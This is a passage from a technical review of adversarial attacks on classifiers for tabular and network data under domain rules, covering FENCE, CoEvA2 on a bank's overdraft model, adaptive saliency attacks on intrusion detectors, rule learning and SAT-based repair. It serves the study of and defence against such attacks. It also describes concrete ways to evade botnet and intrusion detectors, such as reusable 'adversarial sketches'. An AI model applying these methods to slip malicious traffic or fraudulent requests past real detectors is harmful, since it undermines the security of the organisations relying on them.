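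The 2025 and 2026 reports describe no benchmark that uses a tabular dataset of loans, network flows or web pages with its relation constraints. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express linear relations between inputs. Contestants worked around this by building conditions into the network. In one benchmark for an aircraft controller, an extra connection copies the inputs to the output, where the query can refer to them. Ladner and colleagues introduced a new version of the format that accepts linear arithmetic directly. It is still unclear how much domain rules would change the figures in the table. Inequalities may speed up a proof by shrinking the input region, while whole-number requirements and "or" conditions add cases to the search.

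In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found attacks that worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another because the machines rounded differently. A year later, the organisers required the input of a claimed attack to meet its conditions exactly, since any tolerance there would change the problem. This rule is hard to apply to tables, because a computer can rarely satisfy an equation such as the instalment formula to the last digit. An analyst therefore has to choose a tolerance, ideally the one that real records follow, such as rounding to the nearest cent.

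### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness means that no method is fast on every instance, unless P = NP. It doesn't determine how often slow instances occur, or whether a trained model with real rules is one of them. The proof for trees uses ensembles with one tree for each clause and an enormous negative value on a single leaf. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such ensembles, and Kantchelian and colleagues note that common ensembles might be easy to fool in practice. Their solver found the exact minimum for the ordinary tree ensembles they tested.

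There is similar evidence for neural networks. On small networks, the bounds that Weng and colleagues compute from straight lines were within a factor of two or three of the exact values from Reluplex, and took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. Many queries are also evidently easy. In the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple ran PGD and then one round of bounds, with no branching. On a machine without a graphics processor, it solved 149 of the 150 malware queries and 46% of the main track, although it also gave 14 wrong answers.

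Others are hard by design, so the competition doesn't give a random sample either. The organisers of several image benchmarks removed the queries that simple methods could already settle. Another benchmark rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify. SuperSimple solved only 52 of that benchmark's 120 queries, while the two leading tools solved them all. A query's difficulty therefore depends partly on how the network is written, even when the function it computes is the same.

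Training a model to resist attacks can make it much harder to check. Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted trees by adding altered images to the training data in each round, more than 11 million in all. The hardened model still had 1,000 trees, but each could be six levels deep instead of four. The exact search for the smallest attack was still running after a day on a six-core processor, so they had to start the solver from an approximate attack and report the best it could find in an hour. In these results, fooling the hardened model took more changed pixels than fooling any other model, but smaller changes were enough under the other three distances.

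Ladner and colleagues report a test of six neural image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University had trained to make their robustness easier to prove. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unresolved, with rates ranging from 1.3% for the easiest model to 14.3% for the hardest. A timeout leaves open whether an adversarial example exists. Counting it as a failed attack overstates the model's robustness, while counting it as a successful attack may understate it.

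## Hand-written rules and recomputed features, 2019 and 2020

An exact solver can be too slow even when the rules are simple. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) tried Kantchelian and colleagues' exact attack on HELOC, a public credit dataset, with rules that each involved at most two features. After 20 hours, the attack had not produced any adversarial examples that followed the rules.

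A method that takes less computation is to let the attack change only the features an attacker controls, and then recalculate the features that depend on them. In the earlier loan example, when an attack raises the amount from 10,000 to 10,100, the program changes the instalment to 335.46. If the lender also stores the instalment as a share of the applicant's monthly income of 3,000, the program then updates that share from 11.07% to 11.18%. No search is needed, because an expert has already written down which features depend on which. As long as the program updates each feature after the ones it depends on, every formula uses final values, and one pass makes all the equations hold.

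### Families of features in FENCE

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, built a gradient attack on this idea. They group dependent features into families whose members have to change together. Each family has a representative feature, which the attack changes first. One round works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for every feature the attacker can change, and pick the feature with the largest one.
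2. If that feature belongs to no family, move it in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score, and bring the vector back within the ℓ2 limit.
3. If it belongs to a family, move the family's representative and recompute the other members.
4. If the recomputed vector is too far from the original, halve the step and try again.

The recomputation uses a few standard update rules. A range rule clips a value to its bounds. A ratio rule keeps one feature between two multiples of another, such as the byte count between two multiples of the packet count. For an equation of the form a = b / c, the attack changes b, keeps c fixed and sets a to the new quotient. When the attacker adds a record to a group, the program updates the group's total and average, and also its minimum or maximum if the new record lies outside them.

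Chernikova and Oprea show how an attack that ignores these rules can produce inconsistent features. One of their classifiers detects malicious internet domains from a company's web logs. A malicious domain had received 15 connections, all from one address, so its average per address was also 15. The Carlini–Wagner attack, an established gradient method, raised the connections to 233.56 and the average to 59.94. With a single address, the two numbers must be equal, and Chernikova and Oprea give 233.56 as the correct average. That correction makes the features consistent, but 233.56 is still an impossible value because the number of connections must be a whole number.

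FENCE was tested on two neural networks. One detects computers infected with the Neris botnet, using 756 features that summarise a computer's traffic on each port, a numbered channel for one kind of service. The attacker can change 432 of these features by opening extra connections, without disturbing the botnet's existing activity. The network correctly classified 397 of the 407 malicious test records, and FENCE reached a 99% success rate at an ℓ2 distance of 16. In one example, 12 extra connections on the port for encrypted web traffic were enough to evade detection.

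The other network, the domain classifier, has 89 features, 31 of which can be changed. FENCE succeeded on 98.3% of 412 malicious domains at an ℓ2 distance of 20. A version that picked features at random but still moved them along the gradient succeeded on 91.7%. The rate fell to 57% when the step sizes were random as well.

Some of these changes would be hard to make in practice. In one example, FENCE raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years. Chernikova and Oprea note that an analyst can make the feature immutable if it is too hard to change.

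### Recomputing only at the end

Chernikova and Oprea also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the domain classifier and recomputed the dependent features only after the attack had finished. The attack had succeeded on about 98% of the domains at a distance of 20 before this repair, but only 2 of the 412 still fooled the classifier afterwards.

The likely reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack changes almost every feature, including many dependent ones, and the repair overwrites those changes. FENCE changed only about four features on average, and each step accounted for the recomputed values. However, the experiment tested only one repair method, which always keeps the representative's value. Switching to the nearest compliant vector instead might have preserved more of the attacks.

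### A bank's overdraft model

Recomputing during the attack doesn't always work either. Ghamizi and colleagues studied a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, uses to approve or reject overdrafts. The model is a random forest of 500 trees that takes 46 features, 16 of which an attacker can change. The rules compare features with arithmetic expressions or restrict them to a list of values, and an input must satisfy all the rules at once.

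Three ordinary attacks changed the model's decision on 17% to 80% of the requests, but none of the altered requests complied with the rules. Ghamizi and colleagues then modified one of them, an attack designed for decision trees, to leave immutable features alone, check bounds at every change and update dependent features. It still found no altered request that both complied and fooled the model. The attack works by flipping the decisions of individual trees, and updating a dependent feature may flip some of them back.

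Their own method, CoEvA2, evolves a population of 40 candidate records over 10,000 generations. It favours records with a low value of

2·p + d + 100/a + 1000·v

where p is the model's probability for the correct verdict, d is the ℓ2 distance from the original request, a is the overdraft amount and v is the average violation of the rules. Candidates may break rules along the way, but the weight of 1,000 makes violations expensive. In a run of about 24 days, CoEvA2 attacked 4,000 requests that the model had correctly rejected, and found compliant attacks for 8.45% of them, or 338 requests. After the researchers retrained the model on such examples, the same attack no longer worked.

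This rate is far below FENCE's rates, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the rules because the models and data differ. The bank's attacker also controls about a third of the features and must request at least 1,000 currency units.

### Loops and alternatives

Recomputation in one pass requires an order in which every feature comes after the ones it depends on. No such order exists if the dependencies form a loop. Suppose a lender charges a fee of 2% of the total loan and adds it to the cash it pays out:

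- total = cash + fee
- fee = 0.02 · total

With 9,800 in cash, the fee is 200 and the total is 10,000. If an attack raises the cash to 9,898, the first formula gives a total of 10,098 and the second gives a fee of 201.96, so the total no longer equals the cash plus the fee. Each further pass shrinks the error by a factor of 50, and the total approaches the correct value of 10,100. An expert can also remove the loop by solving the equations in advance, which gives total = cash / 0.98.

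In other loops, recomputation never reaches stable values. The rules u = 2v − 1 and v = 2u − 1 both hold only when u and v are 1. If an attack changes u to 1.1, recomputation sets v to 1.2, then u to 1.4 and v to 1.8, and the values keep growing. A solver would prove that u = v = 1 is the only solution.

A rule with an "or" causes a different problem, because it may allow several values and a formula returns only one. In the earlier example of protocols and services, a record that switches from TCP to UDP can't keep SSH as its service, but it could take either DNS or NTP. The two may affect the model differently, and another rule may exclude one of them. If a program tries the excluded one first, it has to go back and try the other, as DPLL does.

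A single pass can also fail when features have bounds. Suppose the lender never accepts an instalment above 11.1% of income. The instalment on the loan of 10,100 exceeds this limit, and clipping its share of income to 11.1% would violate the equation used to compute that share, so the attack has to go back and choose a smaller loan.

### Primary features and the adaptive saliency attack

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, deal with some of these choices by treating certain features as primary, meaning that their values limit the values other features can take. For network traffic, they chose the protocol as the primary feature. It can be TCP, UDP or ICMP, which carries error reports and diagnostic messages. Each rule has the form "if the protocol is TCP, then feature 1 must be in this set, feature 2 in that set, and so on".

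The researchers chose the primary features by hand but took the permitted combinations from the training data. They permitted a feature with a protocol if the two occurred together in at least one training record. In NSL-KDD, a standard intrusion-detection dataset, this rule gives 112 permitted encoded features for TCP, 27 for UDP and 29 for ICMP.

Their attack adapts the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which is designed to change as few features as possible. JSMA selects features whose change would raise the score of the target class, here "benign", and lower the combined score of the others. In the original method, the user decides in advance whether the attack increases or decreases features, while the adaptive version picks the better direction for each feature.

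After each change, the program checks the protocol:

- If only one protocol permits the changed feature, the program switches to that protocol.
- If several do, it keeps the current protocol where possible, and otherwise switches to the permitted one with the highest saliency.
- If all of them do, the protocol stays as it is.

After switching a flow's protocol, the program sets to zero every feature that the new protocol doesn't permit and excludes those features from later changes. For example, the attack might change the service of a UDP flow from TFTP to FTP. FTP works only with TCP, so the program switches the protocol to TCP and sets the UDP-only features to zero.

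Setting features to zero doesn't always fully repair a record. If the attack switches an FTP flow from TCP to UDP, these steps clear FTP but don't choose another service, so the record may end up with none. The rules also cannot express relations between numerical features. Sheatsley and colleagues mention two rates in NSL-KDD, for connections to the same service and to different services, that are direct inverses of each other, but their rules don't lower one when the other rises.

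### Success rates above 95%, and with five features

The adaptive attack made more than 95% of the attacked flows look benign on both NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, a more recent dataset of the same kind. On one NSL-KDD model, it attacked 3,884 flows and succeeded on at least 99% of those in every attack class, changing about four features on average.

That model was weak even before the attack, labelling 2,532 of the 6,416 hostile flows in its test data (39%) as benign. The attack also exploited a skew in the data. It often set the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raised a count of accessed files, because most records with those values were benign.

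Sheatsley and colleagues then looked for a single set of changes that works on many flows. They counted how often the attack had raised or lowered each feature. The n most frequent changes form an "adversarial sketch", which an attacker can apply to any flow without computing gradients. The researchers built sketches from one half of the test data and tried them on the other. Some fooled the NSL-KDD model every time, and in some cases three changes were enough for more than 80% of the flows. Across the network datasets, sketches also fooled other neural networks, trained on separate data, 97% of the time on average, compared with 73% for individually crafted examples.

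Another experiment tested whether attacks remain possible when most features cannot be changed, as might happen if changing them would stop a hostile flow from doing harm. The researchers trained a new model on NSL-KDD and selected the 317 hostile flows that it classified correctly with the most confidence. They then ran the attack under 55,723 random choices of which features to freeze. The success rate began to fall when only about 12 of the 41 features could change, and was slightly below 50% with five. This is a high rate for such confident classifications, but a random set of five features may be easier or harder to exploit than the ones a real attacker controls.

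The same attack had similar success on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, where no such rules apply. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that the constrained domains they studied were as vulnerable as unconstrained ones. The evidence supports this for protocol rules and two rather inaccurate intrusion detectors, but the group's 2021 study found that rules can protect models.

### From features back to objects

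Recomputing features keeps a vector consistent with the written formulas, but an attacker needs a real object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) formalize the difference in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Let φ map an object z to its feature vector x, so that φ(z) = x. In most fields φ has no inverse, because several objects can share one vector and some vectors correspond to no object.

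For example, suppose a model's only features are the number of connections on a port and their smallest, largest and total size in bytes. The vector (3, 200, 700, 2,000) satisfies FENCE's rule for statistics, which requires the average, here about 667, to lie between the smallest and largest values. But three connections with these extremes can total at most 200 + 700 + 700 = 1,600 bytes, so the vector is impossible. An attack that adds whole connections and recomputes the statistics never produces such a vector.

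Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define an attack as a sequence of transformations T applied to the object itself, under four conditions:

- The attacker can carry out every transformation. An attacker may be able to add connections, for instance, but not delete them.
- The object keeps its meaning. A set of tests checks this, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically.
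- The object looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive automatic preprocessing, such as a tool that removes unused code.

If δ is the change that an attack in feature space calls for, the new object has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η contains the side-effect features, the extra changes that come with making the object real. Suppose a port has three connections of 200, 300 and 700 bytes, and δ raises the total by 900 without altering anything else. One new connection of 900 bytes achieves this, but it also raises the count to 4 and the maximum to 900. Three new connections of 300 bytes leave the maximum at 700 but raise the count to 6. The intended change is the same, but the side effects differ.

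With recomputed features, simple formulas give the side effects of a change, so the recomputation can include them. In software, inserting one function may also require libraries, parameters and new names, and their effect on the features is generally impossible to calculate in advance. These side effects may push the model's score in either direction, but they cannot improve on an attack that has already found the best feature vector the rules allow.

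Pierazzi and colleagues prove a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for a real attack to exist. The necessary condition is that some compliant vector fools the model. This result relies on the rules being complete, because an incomplete set may exclude the vector that a real attack would produce. An exact solver's proof that no compliant attack exists therefore rules out real attacks only if the rules are complete. The existence of a compliant vector that fools the model is also sufficient if the rules are sound in a strict sense, meaning that the attacker can turn every compliant change to x into a real object with exactly those features.

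### Hand-written rules in later work

Researchers still write many rules by hand. Besides the 360 botnet rules, Simonetto and colleagues identified 10 relations for loans, 7 of them non-linear. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo, 2023) applies recomputation to card fraud, where an attacker changes raw fields and the model receives features aggregated over time and across related records. Later attacks also include a repair operator that recomputes one side of an equation at each gradient step.

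Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, reused the idea of primary features to filter attack results on NSL-KDD. They ran seven established attacks, rounded the yes-or-no features, and discarded any record with an invalid code, or with a service or flag that did not fit its protocol. For the worst attack, 80.3% of the results were invalid. For most attacks, the filter reduced the measured effect on the classifier, which they call severity, by 52% to almost 100%.

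Grini and colleagues conclude that domain rules make models more robust, but their attacks ignored the rules while searching, and their filter did not try to repair the outputs. On the same dataset, Sheatsley and colleagues exceeded 95% by applying similar protocol rules after every change. The studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but filtering after the search cannot show how well an attack would do if it followed the rules during the search. The filter also doesn't check equations between numerical features, so some of the records it accepts may be impossible.

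El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) formalised four families of hand-written rules in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*. They mainly study how to explain a detector's decisions, but they also use the rules to repair attacks.

| Family | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A duration cannot be negative | Restore a permitted value |
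| Order | Maximum ≥ mean ≥ minimum | Restore the order |
| Protocol gate | Only TCP records have TCP flags | Set the flags to zero |
| Derived field | Range = maximum − minimum | Recompute the range |

The program applies these repairs once, in the order the table lists them. One pass is enough only if no later repair undoes an earlier one, so loops are a problem for this method, as they are for other forms of recomputation.

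El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested the repair on neural networks for four intrusion-detection datasets, limiting attacks to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. On average, repair lowered the success rate of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8%, and that of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step, from 63.7% to 51.5%. A far larger share of attacks survived than the 2 of 412 in Chernikova and Oprea's test, which suggests that how much a late repair weakens an attack depends heavily on the features and the rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not check whether the repaired records stayed within the distance limit or whether real traffic could produce them. They also left for future work an attack that searches only among compliant records, which might succeed more often.

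## Learning the rules from clean data, 2021

A hand-written rule set contains only the rules an expert thought to include. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 14 of the 53 studies in their review defined their rules this way. A program can also learn rules from clean data, because real, unaltered records should all obey them. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues listed every rule of a certain form and deleted those that any record broke. They then used DPLL to repair attacks so that they obeyed the remaining rules.

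### Learning by deletion

The method adapts an algorithm from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which learns a CNF formula from examples that satisfy it, provided no clause has more than a fixed number of literals. The algorithm starts with all possible clauses up to that length, which no example can satisfy together, and deletes every clause that an example breaks. It needs no invalid examples, which helps because datasets of loans or network flows rarely contain any.

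No example breaks a clause of the true formula, so the learned formula keeps all the true clauses. It may also keep false clauses that no example breaks, which can make it reject valid records. It is guaranteed never to accept an invalid record only if the candidate clauses can express the true rules.

Valiant's clauses combine statements that are true or false, but a feature such as the service can take several values. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore let each literal specify a set of permitted values, such as "service is in {DNS, NTP}". Each candidate clause has one such literal for every feature, joined by "or". A set cannot be empty, and it cannot contain every value, because every record would then satisfy the literal. A feature with n values has 2ⁿ − 2 possible sets.

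In the earlier example, the protocol has 2 sets and the service has 6, which makes 12 candidate clauses. Suppose the clean data contain the four valid pairs. The table shows how these pairs reduce the list of candidates.

| Record | Clauses it deletes | Clauses left |
|---|---|---|
| TCP with SSH | UDP or {DNS}; UDP or {NTP}; UDP or {DNS, NTP} | 9 |
| TCP with DNS | UDP or {SSH}; UDP or {SSH, NTP} | 7 |
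| UDP with DNS | TCP or {SSH}; TCP or {NTP}; TCP or {SSH, NTP} | 4 |
| UDP with NTP | TCP or {DNS}; TCP or {SSH, DNS} | 2 |

The two surviving clauses are "TCP or {DNS, NTP}" and "UDP or {SSH, DNS}", the same conditions an expert would write. This result depends on all four pairs appearing in the data. If DNS over UDP were missing, the clause "TCP or {NTP}" would also survive, and the learned rules would reject a valid pair.

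### Continuous features

A continuous feature has too many values to list, so Sheatsley and colleagues first sort its values into bins using OPTICS, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups. A literal can then require, for example, that a rate be between 0.25 and 0.50 or between 0.75 and 1. Some network features form natural groups. Internet packets, for instance, tend to be either small or large. They also chose OPTICS because the user doesn't have to set the number of clusters, which would mean assuming something about the rules before learning them.

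Rules about bins cannot detect a change that stays within a bin. In the earlier loan example, an attack raised the amount from 10,000 to 10,100 and left the instalment at 332.14. If both amounts fall in the same bin, the impossible loan satisfies the same learned rules as the original. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that this weakness could matter for small changes, which most attacks try to make. In their experiments, k-means, a simpler clustering method, gave better results with four to six bins per feature.

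### Limiting the size of the sets

The full list of candidates is usually far too long. Ten features with four values each give 14¹⁰ clauses, or about 289 billion. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore limit each set to at most k values. In Valiant's paper, k instead means the number of literals in a clause. With sets limited to one value, each literal names a single value, and the same ten features give 4¹⁰ clauses, or about a million.

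The choice of k also changes what the rules accept. An appendix to the paper shows this with a small grid. One feature has the values A, B, C and D, and the other has 1, 2, 3 and 4, so there are 16 possible pairs. The data contain four of them: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1).

With k = 1, there are 16 candidate clauses, from "A or 1" to "D or 4". The first three records delete every clause that doesn't contain 4, because a single letter cannot match A, B and C at once. The record (D, 1) then deletes "A or 4", "B or 4" and "C or 4". Only "D or 4" is left, and it accepts 7 of the 16 pairs.

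| k | Candidates | Survivors | Pairs accepted | Accepted but not in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 7 | (D, 2), (D, 3), (D, 4) |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 5 | (D, 4) |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 | none |

The table counts candidates whose sets have exactly k values. Adding the smaller sets would not change which pairs the rules accept.

With k = 3, the rules accept only the training data. Only the pair (D, 4) violates the clause "{A, B, C} or {1, 2, 3}", and every other possible pair likewise has a clause that only it violates. Learning removes the clause that each training record violates, and the remaining 12 clauses reject the 12 other pairs. The same happens with any number of features if each has n values and k is n − 1. An attacker who had to obey such rules could only submit copies of training records.

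Sheatsley and colleagues prove that raising k never makes the rules accept a vector they rejected before. Suppose a clause that survives at k rejects some vector. Adding one more value to each of the clause's sets, while avoiding the vector's own values, gives a new clause that still rejects the vector. Every training record satisfies the old clause, so it also satisfies the new one, whose sets contain the old sets. The new clause therefore survives at k + 1, and the rules still reject the vector.

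For this reason, they use k = 1 in their experiments and call the resulting attacker the worst case, because no other k gives an attacker more freedom. However, a real attacker may have even more freedom, since learned rules can reject records that could really occur, and the attacker can still use them.

How permissive the rules are at k = 1 depends on the features. If every feature has only two values, then k = 1 is also k = n − 1, and the rules accept only the training data. The paper's first example has two yes-or-no features and two records, one with both false and one with both true, so the learned rules accept only those two combinations.

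### Are the learned rules sound?

Sheatsley and colleagues state that their learned rule set "will always be sound". They argue, much as Valiant did, that no clean record breaks a true rule, so the learned rules include all the true ones. This is correct for the full list of candidates, which can express any rule set because it has a separate clause to exclude each possible vector.

The argument fails at k = 1. In the grid, the rule behind the data is that D goes with 1 and every other letter goes with 4. The learned rule "D or 4" also accepts (D, 2), (D, 3) and (D, 4), so it is unsound. The protocol example is worse because the four records eliminate all six candidates, leaving no rule to stop an attack from pairing UDP with SSH. No clause with one value per feature can exclude only that pair. "TCP or DNS" also excludes NTP over UDP, and "TCP or NTP" also excludes DNS over UDP.

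The clauses become weaker with more features, because a record needs to match a clause in only one feature. A clause over 11 features rejects a record only if all 11 of the record's values differ from those in the clause.

The paper acknowledges that a smaller k trades some soundness for rules that generalise. But its experiments all use k = 1, so the guarantee does not cover their results. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured a soundness of only 7.9% for rules learned with k = 1.

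### The cost of learning

The program may have to check every candidate against every record. With k = 1, the running time is proportional to

|E| · |X₁| · |X₂| · … · |X_d|

where |E| is the number of records and |Xᵢ| is the number of values or bins of feature i. Doubling the number of records doubles the time, and so does adding one yes-or-no feature. A feature with ten values multiplies it by ten.

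| Dataset | Records | Candidate clauses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD (network traffic) | 150,000 | 10,000 | 180 s |
| Phishing pages | 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 s |
| CICDDoS2019 (network traffic) | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 4,560 s |
| DREBIN (Android apps) | 120,000 | 560,000 | 8,046 s (estimate) |
| a9a (personal income) | 46,000 | 7.6 million | 39,500 s (estimate) |

These times don't include the binning. As Sheatsley and colleagues configured it, OPTICS compares every pair of records, so doubling the data quadruples the work. With binning, the whole process took just over three days for NSL-KDD and about one day for the phishing data. Random samples of 1% of the records would have worked almost as well, since they consistently recovered 16 of the 18 clusters in NSL-KDD.

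The learning times are manageable only because the researchers first removed most of the features. They cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered the accuracy of their models from 77% to 70%. If each of the 30 dropped features had only two values, keeping them would have multiplied the learning time by about a billion, from three minutes to about 6,000 years. They cut the phishing data from 48 features to 10, and the model was still more than 94% accurate.

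Dropping a feature also drops every rule that involves it. The 11 features kept from NSL-KDD include neither the protocol nor the service, so the program could not have learned that SSH requires TCP for any value of k. In this respect, the learned rules cover less than the hand-built ones in the group's 2020 study, which centred on the protocol.

### Testing the rules on new records

The program learned 5,330 clauses from the full NSL-KDD dataset, about half of the candidates, and 1,995 from the full set of phishing pages, about a quarter of the candidates. To test whether the rules generalise, Sheatsley and colleagues also learned a set from only the training records and checked it against the test records.

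| Dataset | Clauses from training data | Test records that broke a rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 5,874 | 401 | 1.7% |
| Phishing pages | 2,143 | 14 | 0.45% |

Each of these violations means that either the record is faulty or a learned rule is false. Including the test records in the learning reduced the NSL-KDD set from 5,874 clauses to 5,330. If the bins stayed the same, the test records broke 544 clauses, or about 9% of those learned from the training data. For the phishing pages, 14 records broke 148 clauses, or about 7%.

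Valiant's analysis gives a worst-case limit on such errors. Let S be the number of candidates. After 2h(S + ln h) random records, the learned rules reject no more than a share 1/h of valid records, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. This is because while the rules reject more than this share, each new record has a chance above 1/h of deleting a clause, and there are only S clauses to delete. For the 125,973 training records of NSL-KDD and about 10,000 candidates, the analysis guarantees only that the rules reject at most about 16% of valid records, with a probability of 84%, while the measured share is far lower, at 1.7%.

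The low violation rates are good evidence that the rules are nearly complete for records like those in the datasets, but not that they are sound, since an empty rule set would have no violations. To check whether the NSL-KDD rules catch impossible records, Sheatsley and colleagues wrote some inputs that break known rules of network traffic. For example, a connection the other side rejected cannot have carried any data, and a packet with the same address and port for source and destination never gets a reply. The learned rules rejected the inputs that broke these two rules, but this is weaker evidence than rejecting every input that breaks them.

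The program also learned a pattern about connection errors that came almost entirely from probes, attacks that scan a network for open services. This pattern reflects how attackers behaved when the data was collected, and future attackers need not follow it. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2025), in *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking*, try to remove such coincidences. They keep the strongest rules that hold for every record, then a person, or a language model that draws on networking texts, discards those without a sensible meaning.

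### Faulty records and changing data

Deletion assumes that the data contain no errors. A single record of SSH over UDP, produced by a logging fault, would delete "TCP or {DNS, NTP}", the only learned rule that forbids the pair, and correct records could not restore it. Collecting more data removes false rules but also raises the chance that a faulty record will delete a true one. *Generalizing Constraint Models in Constraint Acquisition*, a 2024 paper on learning rules from examples, lists noisy data and too few examples as reasons a learned set may contain wrong rules or lack true ones.

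Learned rules are less fragile when they allow some tolerance. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) looks for a weighted sum of the features that is close to zero in normal records, then requires altered records to keep this sum below its mean plus one standard deviation. In data from a water distribution plant, the sum averaged about 0.01 for normal test records and 0.23 for anomalous ones. One faulty record among thousands has little effect on the limit, unless its values are extreme. However, some normal records break the rule (about 16% if the sums follow a bell curve), and the method finds only linear relations.

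Rules can also change over time. If a service starts to support a new protocol, some old rules become false, and the program deletes them when new records break them. If a service drops a protocol, a rule that used to be false can become true, but the program has already deleted it because of old records. Learning everything again from recent data would solve this, but it would mean repeating the whole computation. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest keeping a log of the clauses that each record breaks. When an expert marks a record as outdated, the program can restore those clauses, except for any that other records also break. The program has to keep checking clauses after deleting them, because otherwise it would log only the first record that broke each one.

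## Repairing vectors by SAT search, 2021

Once a program has learned a set of rules, it can check whether an altered record obeys them. In the same 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues ran an attack to completion, then used DPLL to repair each record that broke the rules by changing a few of its features. The method doesn't require modifying the attack, so it can follow any attack.

The repair of one altered record has five steps:

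1. Check every clause. If the record satisfies them all, return it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, count how many clauses each feature's current value satisfies.
3. Free the features with the lowest counts, up to a share φ of all the features.
4. Fix every other feature at its altered value.
5. Run DPLL on the clauses with the fixed values filled in. It either finds values for the freed features that satisfy every clause or proves that there are none.

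The researchers set φ to 20%. With 10 features in the phishing data and 11 in NSL-KDD, a repair could change two at most.

For a continuous feature, DPLL chooses a bin, and the program then moves the value to the nearest edge of that bin. This keeps the change small for that bin, but DPLL may not choose the nearest bin.

The attack and the repair also had to preserve what a hostile record does. Sheatsley and colleagues approximated this by keeping each feature within the values seen for the record's own class. If denial-of-service flows, which flood a server with traffic, have packet rates between 0.75 and 1 in the data, an altered flow's packet rate must stay in that range. This restriction also gives DPLL fewer values to choose from.

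### Ranking features by clause count

The earlier example with protocols, services and flags shows how the ranking works. It has three rules:

- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.
- The protocol is TCP, or there is no flag.

The record TCP, NTP, SYN violates the second rule. TCP satisfies the other two rules, NTP satisfies only the first, and SYN satisfies none. The counts are therefore 2 for the protocol, 1 for the service and 0 for the flag.

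If the budget allows one freed feature, the program frees the flag. The flag doesn't appear in the second rule, so changing it can't satisfy that rule, and the repair fails. Changing the service to SSH or DNS would have been enough. With two freed features, DPLL can change the service, but it may also change the flag unnecessarily.

Unlike these rules, the rules learned from data name one value for every feature in every clause. Any freed feature can therefore satisfy any single broken clause, but it may not satisfy several at once. If one broken clause requires the service to be SSH and another requires it to be DNS, a different freed feature has to satisfy one of them.

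The ranking is a reasonable guess, since fixed values that satisfy many clauses leave fewer for DPLL to satisfy. However, two fixed features may have high counts because they satisfy the same clauses, which leaves all the others to the freed features. Ben-Tov and colleagues later reused the ranking. Both groups free the features with the lowest counts, though Ben-Tov and colleagues call them the least constrained and Sheatsley and colleagues call them the most constrained.

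### How large the budget should be

A larger φ makes a repair more likely to exist but slows the search. If each feature has six possible values, two freed features have 36 combinations, and ten have about 60 million.

The budget is small mainly because each change to the altered record may undo what the attack achieved. If every feature is free to change, a solution always exists, because the original record satisfies the constraints. But the result then no longer depends on the altered record, and DPLL may return a record unrelated to the attack.

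A search can also limit the number of changes without deciding in advance which features to free. In *DISTANCE-SAT*, Bailleux and Marquis (1999) adapted the DPLL procedure to decide whether a formula has a solution that differs from a given assignment in at most d places. The problem is NP-complete in general. As *Finding Similar/Diverse Solutions in Answer Set Programming* (2011) explains, it becomes easy if d is fixed and the given assignment is complete, because a program can try every set of at most d changes. Ten features, for example, have only 45 pairs. In the example with flags, a search limited to one changed feature would find the new service that the clause count missed.

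### How a repair can undo the attack

In the earlier example, an attack changed a record from TCP with SSH to UDP with SSH, and one possible repair restored the original. Suppose that the record is a hostile flow and that the detector gives 2 points for TCP, 1 for SSH and 3 for NTP, and flags any flow with at least 3 points. The original flow has 3 points and the altered one has 1, so the attack has fooled the detector, but with an impossible record. Four repairs are possible:

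| Repaired record | Changed by the repair | Points | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP with SSH | protocol | 3 | hostile |
| UDP with DNS | service | 0 | benign |
| UDP with NTP | service | 3 | hostile |
| TCP with DNS | both | 2 | benign |

The first repair undoes the attack. The third gives a new record that obeys the rules, but the detector flags it. Only the repairs that use DNS preserve the attack.

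With the flag rule left out, UDP and SSH each satisfy one of the two remaining rules, so their clause counts tie. If the program frees the protocol, unit propagation forces it back to TCP, and the attack is certain to fail. If it frees the service, DPLL can choose either DNS or NTP. The formula contains only the rules and no information about the detector, so it provides no basis for choosing DNS over NTP. In the version of DPLL that Sheatsley and colleagues describe, the choice of the next literal is arbitrary.

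With learned rules, the ranking may even make the repair more likely to undo the attack. A learned clause is kept only if every record in the data satisfies it, so the kept clauses probably tend to contain common values. If an attack changes a feature to a rare value, that feature is likely to have a low count, so the program is likely to free it.

An analyst could avoid this problem by having the solver produce more than one repair. After each repair that fails to fool the model, the program would add a clause that excludes that record and run DPLL again, which the published procedure does not do. In the example, this loop would eventually reach DNS if the solver was free to change the service.

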